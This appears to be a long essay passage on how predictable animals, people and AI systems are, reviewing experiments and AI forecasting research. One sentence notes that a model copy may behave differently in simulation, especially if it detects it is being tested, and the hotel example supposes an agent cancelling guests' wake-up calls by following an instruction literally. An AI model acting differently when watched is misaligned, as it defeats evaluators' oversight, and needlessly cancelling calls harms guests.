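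Nobody knows for certain whether a fly has experiences, so an unpredictable fly is a weaker counterexample to the necessity claim than a roulette wheel. Animal studies are still useful because an experimenter can make the same animal more or less predictable by changing its task, while its awareness presumably stays the same.

### Fruit flies in an empty arena

For *Order in Spontaneous Behavior* (2007), Maye, Hsieh and colleagues glued fruit flies to small copper hooks and suspended each one inside an evenly lit drum 58 mm across. A meter recorded how hard the fly tried to turn. Thirteen flies flew for 30 minutes in a plain white drum, where nothing they did changed what they saw. Two other groups of 13 could rotate the drum by trying to turn. One group's drum had a single black stripe, and the other's had an even pattern of dashes.

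The flies in the empty drum kept turning suddenly in both directions, although nothing around them had changed. Maye and colleagues tested whether the timing of these turns was random. If a turn were equally likely at every moment, the gaps between turns would follow the same pattern as the gaps between clicks of a Geiger counter. The flies produced too many long gaps for that. A random process whose rate also drifts at random could explain the long gaps, but not their order. When the researchers shuffled each fly's gaps, some of the structure disappeared, so the length of a gap depended partly on the ones before it.

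They then fitted models to one part of each recording and used them to predict the rest. Nonlinear models, in which a small cause can have a disproportionately large effect, did better than linear ones. They were only slightly better at predicting the gaps between turns, which remained hard to forecast. The improvement was larger for the continuous record of turning force. Maye and colleagues concluded that the fly's brain contains a largely deterministic "initiator" that operates close to instability and, like a chaotic formula, magnifies tiny differences.

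The flies' turns were therefore less random than the clicks of a Geiger counter, and knowing their past turns helped slightly in predicting the next one. *Approximations of algorithmic and structural complexity validate cognitive-behavioral experimental results*, which discusses the same experiment, also describes the flies' behaviour without stimuli as low in randomness. But even the best models could not predict with any accuracy when the next turn would come. The study's main limits are that the groups were small and that a fly glued to a hook may have been trying to escape, so its behaviour may not have been typical.

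Maye and colleagues also simulated a simple artificial agent. One component triggered turns, and two others produced left and right turns and inhibited each other. The researchers could adjust the agent so that its turning looked like a fly's or had a similar nonlinear signature, but not both at once. Three connected components were still enough to produce varied turns without any outside stimulus.

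### Brembs's biological free will

Björn Brembs, one of the researchers on the fly study, argues in *Towards a scientific concept of free will as a biological trait* (2010) that free will is a trait that animals have to different degrees, and that its biological basis is the brain's ability to vary behaviour. On this view, flies turn unpredictably because they have a little free will, so they are not a case of unpredictability without it.

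Brembs argues that evolution favours this ability because other animals exploit predictable ones. Many fish bend into a C shape and dart away from a sudden change in pressure. The tentacled snake uses its body to startle a fish from one side, so the fish darts straight into its mouth. Cockroaches are harder to catch because they run away from a puff of air at an angle that varies from one escape to the next. Brembs favours a two-stage model of free will, in which the brain first generates options, partly by chance, and then chooses among them according to the animal's desires and motives.

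He thinks all of this requires a "self", but only in the sense that an animal can distinguish the effects of its own movements from events in the world. He does not think it requires consciousness. In a classic experiment, the physiologists von Holst and Mittelstaedt put hoverflies inside a striped cylinder. The flies turned to follow the stripes when the cylinder rotated, but ignored the same apparent motion when their own turning caused it. The experimenters then glued the flies' heads on upside down, which reversed the motion they saw whenever they turned. The flies ran in uncontrollable circles. They had evidently expected their turns to change what they saw in a particular way, which is a simple form of self-knowledge.

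If Brembs is right, flies have both free will and a self in these modest senses, so they are no longer counterexamples to the necessity claim. But his theory does not support that claim either. He considers the freedom to vary behaviour necessary for free will but not sufficient, so an animal could have this freedom without free will. One of his examples is a leech's nervous system removed from the body, which responds to the same electrical pulse sometimes with the pattern for swimming and sometimes with the pattern for crawling. Without a body it cannot move or sense the effects of moving, so it is hard to see how it could be using even Brembs's minimal self. He could reply that it still contains the circuits that give a whole leech its freedom. But then, as on Proudfoot's reading of Turing, we would be calling it free mainly because its responses vary.

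Brembs also describes an experiment in which the biologist Seymour Benzer put flies at one end of a tube and a light at the other. Most ran to the light. Benzer then retested the flies that ran and those that did not as separate groups, and the same percentage ran in each. Steymans, Pujol-Lereis and colleagues (2021), in *Collective action or individual choice*, report that about 70 per cent of flies choose the bright arm of a T-shaped maze. If a fly's first choice does not help predict its second, as in Benzer's experiment, the best forecast is "bright" for every fly, which will be right about 70 per cent of the time. *Predictable or Not* suggests that people can be similar, since their decisions about risk do not necessarily predict their next ones. But Steymans and colleagues think that flies also have individual traits that make them "consistent, but not fully predictable", so a forecaster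 might do better after watching one fly many times.

### Pigeons that earn food by varying

Experimenters can also train animals to be less predictable. Neuringer's *Reinforced Variability in Animals and People* describes an experiment that he and Suzanne Page published in 1985. In each trial, a pigeon made eight pecks, each on either a left or a right key, so 2⁸, or 256, sequences were possible. In the hardest condition, it received food only if its sequence differed from each of its previous 50. Random pecking would succeed on (255/256)⁵⁰, or about 82 per cent, of trials. The pigeons learned to peck in a way that was close to random.

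Page and Neuringer then fed the birds just as often, but regardless of which sequence they pecked. The birds soon came to favour easy sequences, such as eight pecks on the same key. The requirement to vary, not the amount of food, had therefore kept them varying.

An earlier experiment, reported in *Failure to produce response variability with reinforcement* (Schwartz, 1982), had failed to get pigeons to vary their pecking reliably. It rewarded them for pecking a different sequence from the last one, but also required exactly four pecks on each key. The birds earned food on only 36 per cent of trials. Page and Neuringer found that simulated random pecking would have earned food on only 29 per cent, because only 70 of the 256 possible sequences contain four pecks on each key. When they removed the four-peck requirement, the pigeons succeeded on more than 90 per cent of trials.

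In another of their experiments, the same birds learned to repeat one sequence, left-right-right-left-left, when the keys were blue, and to vary their sequences when the keys were red. When the experimenters swapped the colours, the birds' behaviour switched too. A pigeon presumably does not become more self-aware when a light turns red, so training and a coloured light were enough to make it less predictable. The experiment does not rule out that self-awareness would also make a difference.

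A bird can vary its behaviour and still be predictable. A pigeon could satisfy the hardest rule by going through 51 sequences in a fixed order and then starting again. It would earn food every time, and anyone who had the list could predict every peck. Few people would expect a pigeon to memorise such a list, but it may choose its pecks by some simpler rule.

In *A Critical Review of the Support for Variability as an Operant Dimension*, Nergaard and Holth (2020) argue that the birds keep switching between sequences as a side effect of how they are rewarded, not because they have learned to be variable. In their view, a sequence the bird has used recently is likely to go unrewarded and become weaker, while rarely used sequences earn food and become stronger. If this is correct, a forecaster with a full record of a bird's pecks and rewards might predict its behaviour better than chance.

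Both sides cite the effect of pauses. In one experiment, pigeons that could peck freely met the requirement to vary in fewer than 32 per cent of sequences. When the lights went out for two seconds after every peck, they met it in about 75 per cent. Neuringer has argued that the brain contains a process that generates random choices, and that remembering earlier pecks interferes with it. The effect of the pauses fits this theory, since they give the bird time to forget. Nergaard and Holth reply that delays normally make it harder for animals to learn what earns a reward, so it would be odd for pauses to increase variability if reward reinforced it directly. Neither explanation of how the birds come to vary requires them to be self-aware.

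### Rats against a computer

Wild animals often face opponents that learn. In *Behavioral Variability through Stochastic Choice and Its Gating by Anterior Cingulate Cortex* (2014), Tervo, Proskurin and colleagues had rats play a version of matching pennies against a computer. On each trial, the rat chose one of two openings and was rewarded if the computer failed to predict its choice.

Against weaker opponents, the rats used the history of the game to predict the computer's choices, and chose accordingly. Against an opponent they could not beat this way, they switched to choosing more or less at random, which is the recommended strategy in game theory for this situation, and ignored which of their recent choices had been rewarded. The switch depended on noradrenaline, a chemical messenger, acting in the anterior cingulate cortex, a region at the front of the brain that normally helps animals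 use past results.

The experiment is good evidence that a rat's predictability depends partly on its opponent. But the rats' choices were random only relative to the methods the computer and the researchers used, and a better method might have found a pattern. The experiment also does not show that the rats understood what their opponent was doing, because a brain could switch to random choice simply because its other strategies had stopped working.

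People sometimes make a similar switch at the wrong time. *Balancing model-based and memory-free action selection under competitive pressure* reports that players of a competitive fox-and-rabbit game tended to choose more randomly after a loss, and those who did so most were less successful. Random choice protects a player from a stronger opponent but gives up the chance to exploit a weaker one.

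### People who try to be random

People are more self-aware than pigeons and can understand an instruction to be unpredictable, but they follow it badly. Neuringer notes that in 60 years of studies, researchers asked people to call out heads and tails or digits at random and could almost always tell the results from a random sequence.

In an experiment Neuringer published in 1986, students typed the digits 1 and 0 as randomly as they could. Their first 6,000 digits, typed without feedback, failed tests of randomness, as in the other studies. Neuringer then showed them how they were scoring on one statistical test of randomness, and added another each time they passed, until there were ten. By the end, their digits were indistinguishable from a random sequence on all ten tests and on some, but not all, of the others he tried. People can therefore learn to be less predictable, at least to a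 forecaster who relies on these tests. The students needed training to do this, much as the pigeons did, even though they knew they were supposed to be unpredictable.

Two engineers at Bell Telephone Laboratories built machines to exploit this weakness. *SEER, A SEquence Extrapolating Robot* (Hagelbarger, 1956) describes a machine made of relays (electrically operated switches) that played matching pennies against people. It won 5,218 of 9,795 rounds, or about 53 per cent. If the players had chosen at random, the standard deviation of its win rate would have been about half a percentage point, so a result more than three points above 50 per cent was very unlikely to be luck.

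Claude Shannon built a simpler machine, which he described in a 1953 memo, "A Mind-Reading (?) Machine". As Boing Boing's *can you beat this mind reading machine invented in 1953* (2023) explains, it looked for patterns in its opponent's behaviour and predicted that they would continue. It distinguished eight situations, according to whether the player had won or lost each of the last two rounds and had repeated or changed their move in between. For example, a player who lost, changed their move and lost again might usually change back. If the player had responded the same way the last two times a situation arose, the machine predicted that they would do so again. Otherwise it guessed at random.

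A three-point advantage leaves most of the players' choices unexplained, but a machine with a very small memory still did better than chance against people who were trying not to be predicted.

### Where people will be

Outside the laboratory, most people are not trying to be unpredictable. In *Limits of Predictability in Human Mobility*, Song, Qu and colleagues (2010) studied three months of records showing which phone tower handled each call for 50,000 anonymous mobile phone users. They asked how accurately anyone could predict a person's location in the next hour from their past movements.

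The answer depends on entropy, which measures the remaining uncertainty in bits, where one bit is the uncertainty of a fair coin toss. If we knew only how many places a typical user visited, our uncertainty would be about six bits, as if the user were equally likely to be in any of 64 places. Taking into account how often the user went to each place, and in what order, reduced the uncertainty to about 0.8 bits, equivalent to fewer than two equally likely places.

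Song and colleagues converted this into a limit on accuracy by means of Fano's inequality. If a person visits *N* places and has an entropy of *S* bits, the highest possible accuracy Π satisfies:

S = −Π log₂ Π − (1 − Π) log₂(1 − Π) + (1 − Π) log₂(N − 1)

With 65 places and an entropy of 0.79 bits, the upper limit on predictability, Π, is 0.93. The typical limit was 93 per cent, and it varied little between people who travelled a lot and those who stayed near home.

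The 93 per cent figure is an upper bound on how accurately any method could predict people's movements from these records, though people often repeat it as if a computer had achieved it. Guessing that each person was in their usual place for the hour was right about 70 per cent of the time. The bound doesn't apply to someone with better information, such as a friend who has seen the person's diary. It also rests on an estimate, because the phone records lacked a location for most hours, and the team chose people who used their phones fairly often.

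Predicting where someone will be in an hour is also easy when they are asleep or at work. Ikanovic and Mollgaard (2017), in *An alternative approach to the limits of predictability in human mobility*, used GPS data from 604 people to study how predictable each person's next location was, regardless of when they moved. The upper bound on predictability fell to 71 per cent.

### How children's lives turn out

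*Measuring the predictability of life outcomes with a scientific mass collaboration* (Salganik, Lundberg and colleagues, 2020) describes a much harder task, the Fragile Families Challenge, in which 160 teams used data on 4,242 American families to predict six outcomes when the child was 15. Researchers had recorded almost 13,000 variables about the families between each child's birth and the age of nine. The outcomes were the child's school grades, the child's "grit" (perseverance), whether the household suffered material hardship, whether it was evicted, whether the main carer lost a job, and whether the main carer took part in job training. The organisers gave the teams the outcomes for half the families and kept others back for the final test.

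The measure of success, R², compares a model's squared errors with those of someone who predicts the average for every family:

R² = 1 − (sum of the model's squared errors) / (sum of squared errors from predicting the average)

A perfect model scores 1, and predicting the average scores about 0. The best models scored about 0.2 for material hardship and school grades, and only about 0.05 for the other four outcomes. Since √0.8 is about 0.89, a model that scores 0.2 has a typical error only 11 per cent smaller than predicting the average does, which would cut an error of 0.7 grade points to about 0.62. The teams' complicated methods did little better than a simple model with four variables chosen by the organisers.

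Free choices by the children and their parents may account for some of the remaining error, but so may many other events, such as a parent losing a job because a factory closes or a landlord selling the family's home. Six years also passed between the last data the teams saw and the outcomes. The results show that these teams could not predict these outcomes well from these data, but they provide little evidence about whether someone could predict what a particular teenager will do this afternoon.

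### Predicting a choice from brain activity

Brain scans offer a way to predict a person's choice without using their past behaviour. Soon, Brass and colleagues (2008), in *Unconscious determinants of free decisions in the human brain*, asked 14 people in a scanner to press a left or right button whenever they felt like it. The participants watched a series of letters and reported which one was on the screen when they decided. A program trained on the scans used brain activity from up to ten seconds before the reported decision to predict the button correctly about 60 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing.

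The result became famous as evidence that the brain decides before we do. But the program was wrong four times in ten, so it had not detected a settled decision and may have detected only a leaning towards one button. The participants' earlier choices could also explain the result, because people do not choose randomly between two buttons. Lages and Jaworska (2012) found that a program given only a person's previous responses could predict such choices about as well as one using brain scans.

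The case for early unconscious decisions also relied on the readiness potential, a slow rise in the brain's electrical activity that begins a second or more before a spontaneous movement. In *An accumulator model for spontaneous neural activity prior to self-initiated movement*, Schurger, Sitt and Dehaene (2012) proposed that much of this rise reflects random fluctuations rather than a decision. In their model, brain activity drifts up and down, and the person moves when it happens to cross a threshold. Researchers align their recordings to the moment of movement and average them backwards in time, so they include only the stretches that ended in a crossing. The average therefore rises steadily, even though each individual rise was partly random. Similarly, a share price will usually have been rising in the hour before it first reached £10, even if nobody planned this.

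Schurger's model is about when people move, whereas Soon's experiment was about which button they chose. Rolls (2012), in *Willed action, free will, and the stochastic neurodynamics of decision-making*, applies an idea similar to Schurger's to the choice itself. In his model, neurons fire partly at random, and their activity before someone sees the options can tip the decision one way. An observer who measured that activity could partly predict the choice before the person made it. *There Is No Free Won’t* similarly attributes decisions to hold back from acting at least partly to random background fluctuations in the brain.

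If these models are right, some of the unpredictability of human choices comes from noise in neurons and not from awareness. The experiments don't rule out a role for awareness, however. Choosing between two buttons for no reason is very different from deciding whether to change jobs, and thinking hard about a decision may make someone harder or easier to predict.

### Centaur and its critics

*A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition* (Binz et al., 2025) describes Centaur, a language model trained to predict human choices. Binz and colleagues collected the results of 160 psychology experiments, in which about 60,000 people had made more than ten million choices. They wrote out each person's session as text and used it to train a version of Meta's Llama model to predict the next choice.

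Centaur predicted the choices of people whose data were not in its training set, and in almost every experiment it did better than models that psychologists had designed for that task. Binz and colleagues scored each model by the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the person's actual choice, so lower scores are better. Centaur averaged 0.44 and the psychologists' models 0.56, which correspond to typical probabilities of about 64 and 57 per cent. Centaur's input included each person's earlier choices in the session, which a forecaster meeting that person for the first time would not have.

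Critics mostly accept that Centaur predicts well within its data but deny that it works like a human mind. Bowers and colleagues (2025), in *Centaur: A model without a theory*, found that it could recall 256 digits in a memory test, whereas most people manage about seven, and produce reaction times of one millisecond. Liu and Ding (2025), in *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?*, replaced task descriptions with an instruction to always give the same answer. In some tasks, Centaur still predicted the original participants' choices well, which suggests that it relied on patterns in the answers without understanding the instructions.

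This is a serious objection to Centaur as a theory of the mind but a weaker one to its success as a forecaster, because a model can predict behaviour correctly without working the way the mind does. It does give us less reason to trust Centaur outside the kinds of experiment it was trained on. Psychology experiments usually offer a few options and repeat the same sort of decision many times, unlike most situations in life.

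### Why the percentages do not form a scale

These results cannot be ranked to show that people are 93 per cent predictable in one respect and 60 per cent in another. The figures measure different things, the forecasters had different information, and some of the figures are not measures of accuracy.

| Study | What the forecaster knew | What it had to predict | Baseline | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
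| Hagelbarger | Earlier moves in the game | The next of two moves | 50% | About 53% correct |
| Song and colleagues | Past locations | Location in the next hour | About 70%, from guessing the usual place | Upper bound of 93% |
| Salganik and colleagues | Data from birth to age nine | Six outcomes at age 15 | The average outcome | R² of about 0.05 to 0.2 |
| Soon and colleagues | Brain activity | Left or right button | 50% | About 60% correct |
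| Binz and colleagues | The task and earlier choices | The next choice in an experiment | 57% typical probability, from specialised models | 64% typical probability |

The results are slightly easier to compare after allowing for the baseline. Soon's program reduced errors from the 50 in 100 expected from guessing to 40, a cut of 20 per cent. Hagelbarger's machine cut them by about 7 per cent. A method that reached Song's upper bound would remove 77 per cent of the errors left by guessing the usual place, but nobody in that study had such a method. The Fragile Families teams' best R² of 0.2 refers to squared errors on a numerical scale, not wrong guesses, so it does not mean that they did as well as Soon's program.

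The people in these studies also differed in how much they gained by being unpredictable. Hagelbarger's players lost a point whenever the machine guessed correctly, whereas commuters gain nothing by going to a different office every day. The human results don't show how predictable a less self-aware creature would be at the same task.

To test whether awareness contributes to unpredictability, researchers would need to give different species the same task and use the same forecaster for all of them. A preprint, *Behavioural and neural mechanisms for stochastic choices in mixed strategy games*, comes closer to this than the other studies. It compares monkeys with another species playing the same competitive game and finds that both use a random strategy, but in different ways. Brain imaging during the random choices showed that information about the latest reward was still present in the cortex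 but no longer influenced the next choice. Species also differ in memory, eyesight and experience, so a difference in predictability would not by itself show that awareness was the cause.

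## Whether the predictability of people carries over to machines

People are predictable enough that a friend who agrees to meet at six usually turns up. Some people infer from this that machines will be predictable too. One argument is that people have free will and we can still predict them fairly well, so machines, which lack it, must be at least as easy to predict. Another is that people are very complicated machines, so if we can predict them, we can predict artificial machines as well.

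### What the argument needs

The version of the argument about free will works only if free will is the main thing that makes behaviour hard to predict. But a pseudorandom generator, which nobody thinks has free will, is much harder to predict without its seed than most commuters are. Even if free will is one source of unpredictability, a machine without it may still be unpredictable for other reasons.

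The version of the argument about complicated machines works only if people are predictable because they are machines. But a sense of "machine" broad enough to include people covers both a clock and Turing's Manchester program, whose replies no outsider could predict. We can therefore infer very little about how predictable something is from the fact that it is a machine.

Both versions also treat people as equally predictable in all respects, although it is much easier to predict where someone will be in an hour than what grades a child will get in six years.

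A machine can be predictable without having what makes people predictable, such as a conscience or a fear of prison. A thermostat has neither, and its behaviour is easy to predict from its setting and the room temperature. Some people are therefore wrong to argue that machines must be unpredictable because they lack these things.

A better argument would look at causes. If a drug works in mice by blocking a certain enzyme, we have good reason to expect it to work in people only if people have that enzyme too. Similarly, we need to know what makes people predictable and whether an artificial agent shares it.

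### What makes people predictable to one another

We seldom know exactly what someone will do, but we often know roughly what to expect. In *Artificial Agency and Large Language Models*, van Lier and Muñoz-Gil (2024) give the example of a cat that likes pushing things off tables. Its owners cannot be sure it will push the next mug, but they know enough to stop leaving mugs there. In this account, what an agent does depends on what it has learned and achieved as an individual, how it can act, and its surroundings. They do not assume that an agent must be alive or conscious, so we can examine the same three factors in people and machines. They concluded that the language models of the time were not yet agents in this sense.

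People's bodies explain much of the regularity in their behaviour. Everyone has to eat and sleep, and nobody can be in two places at once. An office worker who is at her desk at noon will probably go to lunch soon and will almost certainly be at home by midnight. An AI agent does not get hungry or tired, and copies of it can work in many places at the same time. It does have limits, such as how much text it can process at once, but most users do not know when it will reach those limits.

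Upbringing and culture carry over better. Someone who asks a stranger to keep an eye on a bag does not expect the stranger to stare at it, because both of them grew up with the phrase. Language models learn many of these conventions from human text, but they don't always use words quite as people do. *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?* (2026) found that models consistently took expressions of probability to mean higher probabilities than people did. If a model that does this writes that side effects are "unlikely", a patient who assumes it uses the word as people do may think the risk is lower than the model's own estimate. Because the difference is consistent, a patient who knew about it could correct for it.

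Laws and incentives make people more predictable because most people want to keep their jobs and stay out of prison. A club treasurer who could steal the subscriptions probably won't. Nobody can deter an AI agent by threatening it with prison, although its training may have taught it to follow rules and the company that runs it can be sued. Engineers can also make an action impossible for an agent, which the law cannot do for a treasurer. For example, they can prevent an agent from emptying the club's bank account by not giving it access.

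We also predict people's behaviour from their records. A woman who has been punctual for 20 years will probably be punctual tomorrow, because people's characters tend to change slowly. A language model may be only a few months old, and its developer can replace it overnight with a new version under the same name. But a popular model can handle more conversations in a week than a person has in a lifetime, which is an excellent record for anyone who can see it, though users usually cannot. Even a perfect record may be of little use for predicting behaviour in a new setting, as Bellot and colleagues proved.

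People work slowly enough that others have time to correct their predictions about them. If a clerk misunderstands the rules and wrongly approves 12 refunds an hour, a supervisor who checks after an hour will find 12 mistakes. If an agent makes the same error 50 times a minute, the supervisor will find 3,000. The agent's next decision may be no harder to predict than the clerk's, but a wrong prediction about the agent leads to many more wrongly approved refunds before anyone notices.

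Finally, people are built like the people they predict, so we can often guess that a remark will embarrass a colleague by imagining how we would feel ourselves. People have also developed words such as "smart" and "shy" over thousands of years to explain and predict one another, as Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025) note in the preprint *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*. They think that some of psychologists' terms, including "reasoning" and "comprehension", are meaningful when applied to machines, but that others, such as "working memory", are not very informative about an AI system.

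### Judging a model by a few answers

We often judge people's abilities from small samples. If a student solves a hard physics problem, we assume she can also do simple arithmetic, and we are nearly always right. Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, studied what happens when people reason this way about language models. Participants estimated how likely a model was to answer a question correctly. They then saw how the model had answered a different question and could revise their estimate. The researchers collected 18,972 of these judgements, using questions from 79 tasks.

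For most randomly chosen pairs of questions, seeing one answer did not change people's expectations about the other. But the changes that did occur were regular. BERT, a small language model trained on these judgements, predicted which pairs would change someone's estimate with an AUC of 0.81. AUC is the probability that a forecaster gives a higher score to a randomly chosen pair that changed an estimate than to one that did not. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect forecaster scores 1.

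The language models did not always match these regular expectations. People who saw Llama 2, a model from Meta, work out a quantity in economics became more confident that it could do basic arithmetic, but it got a sum wrong. It also kept track of football players swapping positions, then failed at an almost identical puzzle. It correctly answered a question about the philosopher David Hume's view of morality, but could not tell which of two people had done something clearly wrong.

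These mistaken expectations can make a more capable model less useful. Vafa and colleagues imagine one model that can do only arithmetic and another that can do arithmetic and multivariable calculus, but not single-variable calculus, which is simpler. A user might soon learn to give the first model only arithmetic, and it would always be right. If the user concludes that the second model can do any mathematics and gives it 100 questions of each of the three kinds, it will get only 200 out of 300 right.

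To measure this effect, the researchers scored eight models by how well people's expectations fitted their answers. Let *y* be 1 if the model's answer is right and 0 if it is wrong, and let *b* be the probability that a person gives to a right answer. Each case then scores

*yb* + α(1 − *y*)(1 − *b*)

and dividing the total by the highest possible score gives a result between 0 and 1. The number α determines how much confidence in a wrong answer matters. Setting α to 1 suits someone who will use a model whenever it is more likely to be right than wrong, and setting it to 99 suits someone who wants to be 99 per cent sure.

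Vafa and colleagues found that GPT-4, the most capable of the eight models, scored highest when α was 1, at 0.57, but lowest when α was 99. This is probably because a strong model gives people more right answers to generalise from, which makes them overconfident about the questions it will get wrong. When α was 99, the eight scores ranged only from 0.379 to 0.392, so the result is stronger evidence that GPT-4's greater ability did not help cautious users than that it harmed them.

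The scores also relied on BERT's estimates of what people would expect. Participants saw only one answer before revising their judgements, whereas people who use a model every day may learn where it fails. Still, the study shows that a way of judging ability can work well for people but badly for a model.

### Failing at easy questions

*Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable* (Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues, 2024), an earlier study also led by Lexin Zhou, tested whether models fail at the questions people find hard. The researchers gave 32 models from the GPT, LLaMA and BLOOM families problems in addition, anagrams, geography, science and reorganising information, such as changing the times in an agenda. They rated each question from 0 to 100 based on how likely people thought the average person was to get it wrong.

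These ratings were useful because the models generally got fewer answers right as the questions became harder for people. But the models made mistakes at almost every level of difficulty. Every LLaMA model got less than 60 per cent of the easiest questions right. GPT-4 did better than its predecessor mainly on questions of medium or high difficulty, although it was almost perfect on easy science questions.

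Zhou and colleagues describe how this can mislead a user. A model that correctly adds 50-digit numbers might fail when someone types "Add 3913 and 92" but get "3913 + 92 =" right. A person who could do the longer sum would hardly ever do this.

People also tend to signal when a question is beyond them, for example by hesitating or admitting that they don't know. The early models often failed to give a proper answer to questions they could not handle. Later ones answered nearly everything, so plausible but wrong answers replaced many of these non-answers. People whom the researchers asked to check the models' answers often accepted wrong ones. Easy additions were an exception, as were many of the anagrams, since it is simple to check whether a word uses the right letters.

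The study did not cover models that use outside tools or reason at length before answering, as many models now do. In a companion document, Zhou and colleagues list similar failures by newer models, including o1-preview and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but these individual examples do not show how often such failures happen. All of these models are now old.

More recent work suggests that the best models have become more consistent but still fail in ways users would not expect. *Revisiting the Reliability of Language Models in Instruction-Following* (2025) compares how often models follow an instruction with how reliably they follow ten closely related versions of it. On instructions about word count, GPT-5 scored 96 per cent on the ordinary test and 88 per cent on the stricter test with ten versions. Qwen3-32B, a smaller model from Alibaba, fell from 83 to 40 per cent.

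A careful employee who can write a 200-word summary of one report can normally do the same for a similar one, so these drops would be surprising in a person. But GPT-5's failures may not be random. If it failed at random on 4 per cent of versions, it would get all ten right only about 66 per cent of the time (0.96¹⁰ ≈ 0.66). It actually scored 88 per cent, which suggests that its failures are concentrated on certain instructions, provided that the new versions are about as hard as the originals. Someone who found out which instructions cause trouble could predict many of the failures.

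On some tests there are few failures to predict. *Benchmarking five large language models in medical genetics* reports nearly perfect scores on multiple-choice questions, with mistakes concentrated in questions about probability and areas where scientific knowledge is changing. But a high score does not guarantee that a model will succeed every time. In *Beyond accuracy*, a study of models as tools for medical assessment, some models performed flawlessly on one run and failed completely on another.

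### Advantages that forecasters have with machines

In some respects, a language model should be easier to predict than a person. It has learned from human writing, so what people usually write is a good first guess at what it will write. For example, anyone can guess roughly what a model will write when asked for a birthday message to a colleague. This way of guessing is less useful for unusual requests, because human writing comes from both honest people and swindlers, and a model can imitate either.

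Engineers can also copy a model and put it through the same situation 1,000 times, with no memory of earlier runs, to measure how often it responds in each way. Nobody can do this with an employee to find out how often she loses her temper. Engineers can also record every calculation inside the model, although they may not understand what the calculations mean. But a copy may behave differently in a simulation than in real use, especially if it detects that it is being tested. Most customers of an AI company also have no access to the model's weights, so they can't copy it or record its calculations.

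Watching one model may also help to predict another. In the medical genetics study, models from different families gave identical wrong answers to some of the hardest questions. This may be because developers train their models on much of the same text, but the study could not establish the cause.

In *Predictable Artificial Intelligence* (2023), the computer scientist José Hernández-Orallo and his colleagues propose a field of research on anticipating how well AI systems will work. They argue that when a delivery robot loses a parcel, the key question is whether anyone could have foreseen it, not whether anyone can explain it afterwards. They do not want to predict everything a system does. A company that asks for a marketing speech may want surprising wording, but it would like to know in advance that the speech will not offend anyone.

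Researchers have used six imaginary self-driving systems, all with the same average performance of 62.5 per cent, to show how predictability can differ. One has trouble mainly on winding roads and another mainly in fog, so passengers can choose when to use them. Others fail without any simple pattern. Passengers cannot see this difference from the average. *PredictaBoard* (2025), which adapts its definitions from earlier work, formally defines a system's unpredictability as the smallest average error that any forecaster of a certain type can achieve with limited resources, so the value depends on the forecaster.

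In *General scales unlock AI evaluation with explanatory and predictive power*, Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2026) make the most thorough attempt so far to forecast models' success on single questions. They rated 16,108 questions from 63 tasks on 18 scales, which measure how much a question requires abilities such as logical reasoning or knowledge of subjects such as natural science. They chose scales that could apply to any kind of intelligence, partly because the population of machines is "much more arbitrary and changing" than that of people. A model's ability on each scale is the level of demand at which it gets about half the questions right.

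For example, a smaller model derived from DeepSeek-R1 had an ability of 4.5 in quantitative reasoning. It should therefore do well on school mathematics problems that demand about 2 and much worse on olympiad problems that demand 4 or 5. It got 90.5 per cent of the school problems right and 13.3 per cent of the hardest olympiad problems.

Zhou and colleagues then trained a program to forecast from these ratings whether each of 15 models would answer a question correctly. They compared it with a language model they had trained to forecast from the question's text, and with a simpler program that used numerical summaries of the words. The table gives the average AUC for each method. A forecaster who knew only a model's overall success rate would score 0.5, because they would give every question the same chance of a correct answer.

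| Forecasting method | Familiar kinds of question | New tasks | New benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ratings of what the question demands | 0.84 | 0.81 | 0.75 |
| Language model reading the question | 0.84 | 0.79 | 0.69 |
| Numerical summaries of the words | 0.81 | 0.74 | 0.48 |

The ratings were useful even on new benchmarks (standard sets of test questions), where the word summaries were no better than guessing. But some models became much harder to forecast on these benchmarks. According to the 2025 preprint by Zhou and colleagues, the AUC fell only from 0.88 to 0.83 for GPT-4o, but from 0.85 to 0.71 for o1, a model that reasons at length before answering. They think the main reason is that their data contained too few varied and very difficult questions. If so, better data would improve the forecasts. None of the 15 models was newer than early 2025, so the figures may not apply to current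 systems.

These numbers are also easy to misread. On its web page about the research, *ADeLe*, Microsoft claims about 88 per cent accuracy in predicting how models such as GPT-4o will perform on new tasks. This appears to come from GPT-4o's AUC of 0.88, which is not the percentage of forecasts that were correct. That AUC is also for familiar kinds of question, and the AUC for new tasks was 0.85.

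A more important limit is that these forecasts predict only whether a model will succeed. Suppose a forecaster correctly gives a travel agent program an 80 per cent chance of booking the right flight. In the other 20 per cent of cases, the program might book nothing, choose the wrong date or buy ten tickets, and the forecast does not show which is most likely. Some researchers have begun to measure what models tend to do as well as what they can do. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (2026) does this, and also uses the demand ratings to estimate risk before a model answers.

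### The same instruction to a person and an agent

Suppose the manager of two hotels, tired of complaints about noise, sends both the same message one evening, "Nobody is to be disturbed before noon tomorrow, whatever happens." At one hotel the message goes to a night receptionist who has worked there for four years, and at the other to an AI agent that handles bookings, wake-up calls and messages to guests. At each hotel, six guests with early flights have asked for a wake-up call at 5.30.

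The owner hears about the message and wants to predict whether these guests will get their calls. The table lists what the owner knows or could find out.

| | The receptionist | The agent |
|---|---|---|
| Understanding of the message | She knows hotels and will almost certainly realise that the manager was not thinking of these guests | It has learned from a great deal of text about hotels and will probably interpret the message correctly |
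| Past behaviour | Four years of nights at this desk | Perhaps thousands of nights in other hotels, in records that only the developer can see |
| Changes since then | Probably few | Possibly a new version last week |
| Consequences | She would have to face six angry guests, and might lose her job | None that the owner can rely on to influence it |
| Limits on action | She works at human speed and can ask a colleague | It can cancel all six calls in a second, unless its permissions prevent this |
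| Imagining oneself in their place | Usually a good guide | An uncertain guide |
| Trying it out beforehand | The owner can ask her what she would do | An engineer can give copies of it the same message many times |

With only the information an owner normally has, the owner can predict that the receptionist will make the calls or ring the manager first. The owner would be less sure what the agent would do, particularly if it has always followed instructions exactly.

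An engineer with access to the agent could make a much better prediction. If she gives the message to 100 copies with realistic bookings and six cancel the calls, she can estimate the chance of cancellation at about 3 to 12 per cent. Nobody can get such an estimate for the receptionist, because she can go through the night only once.

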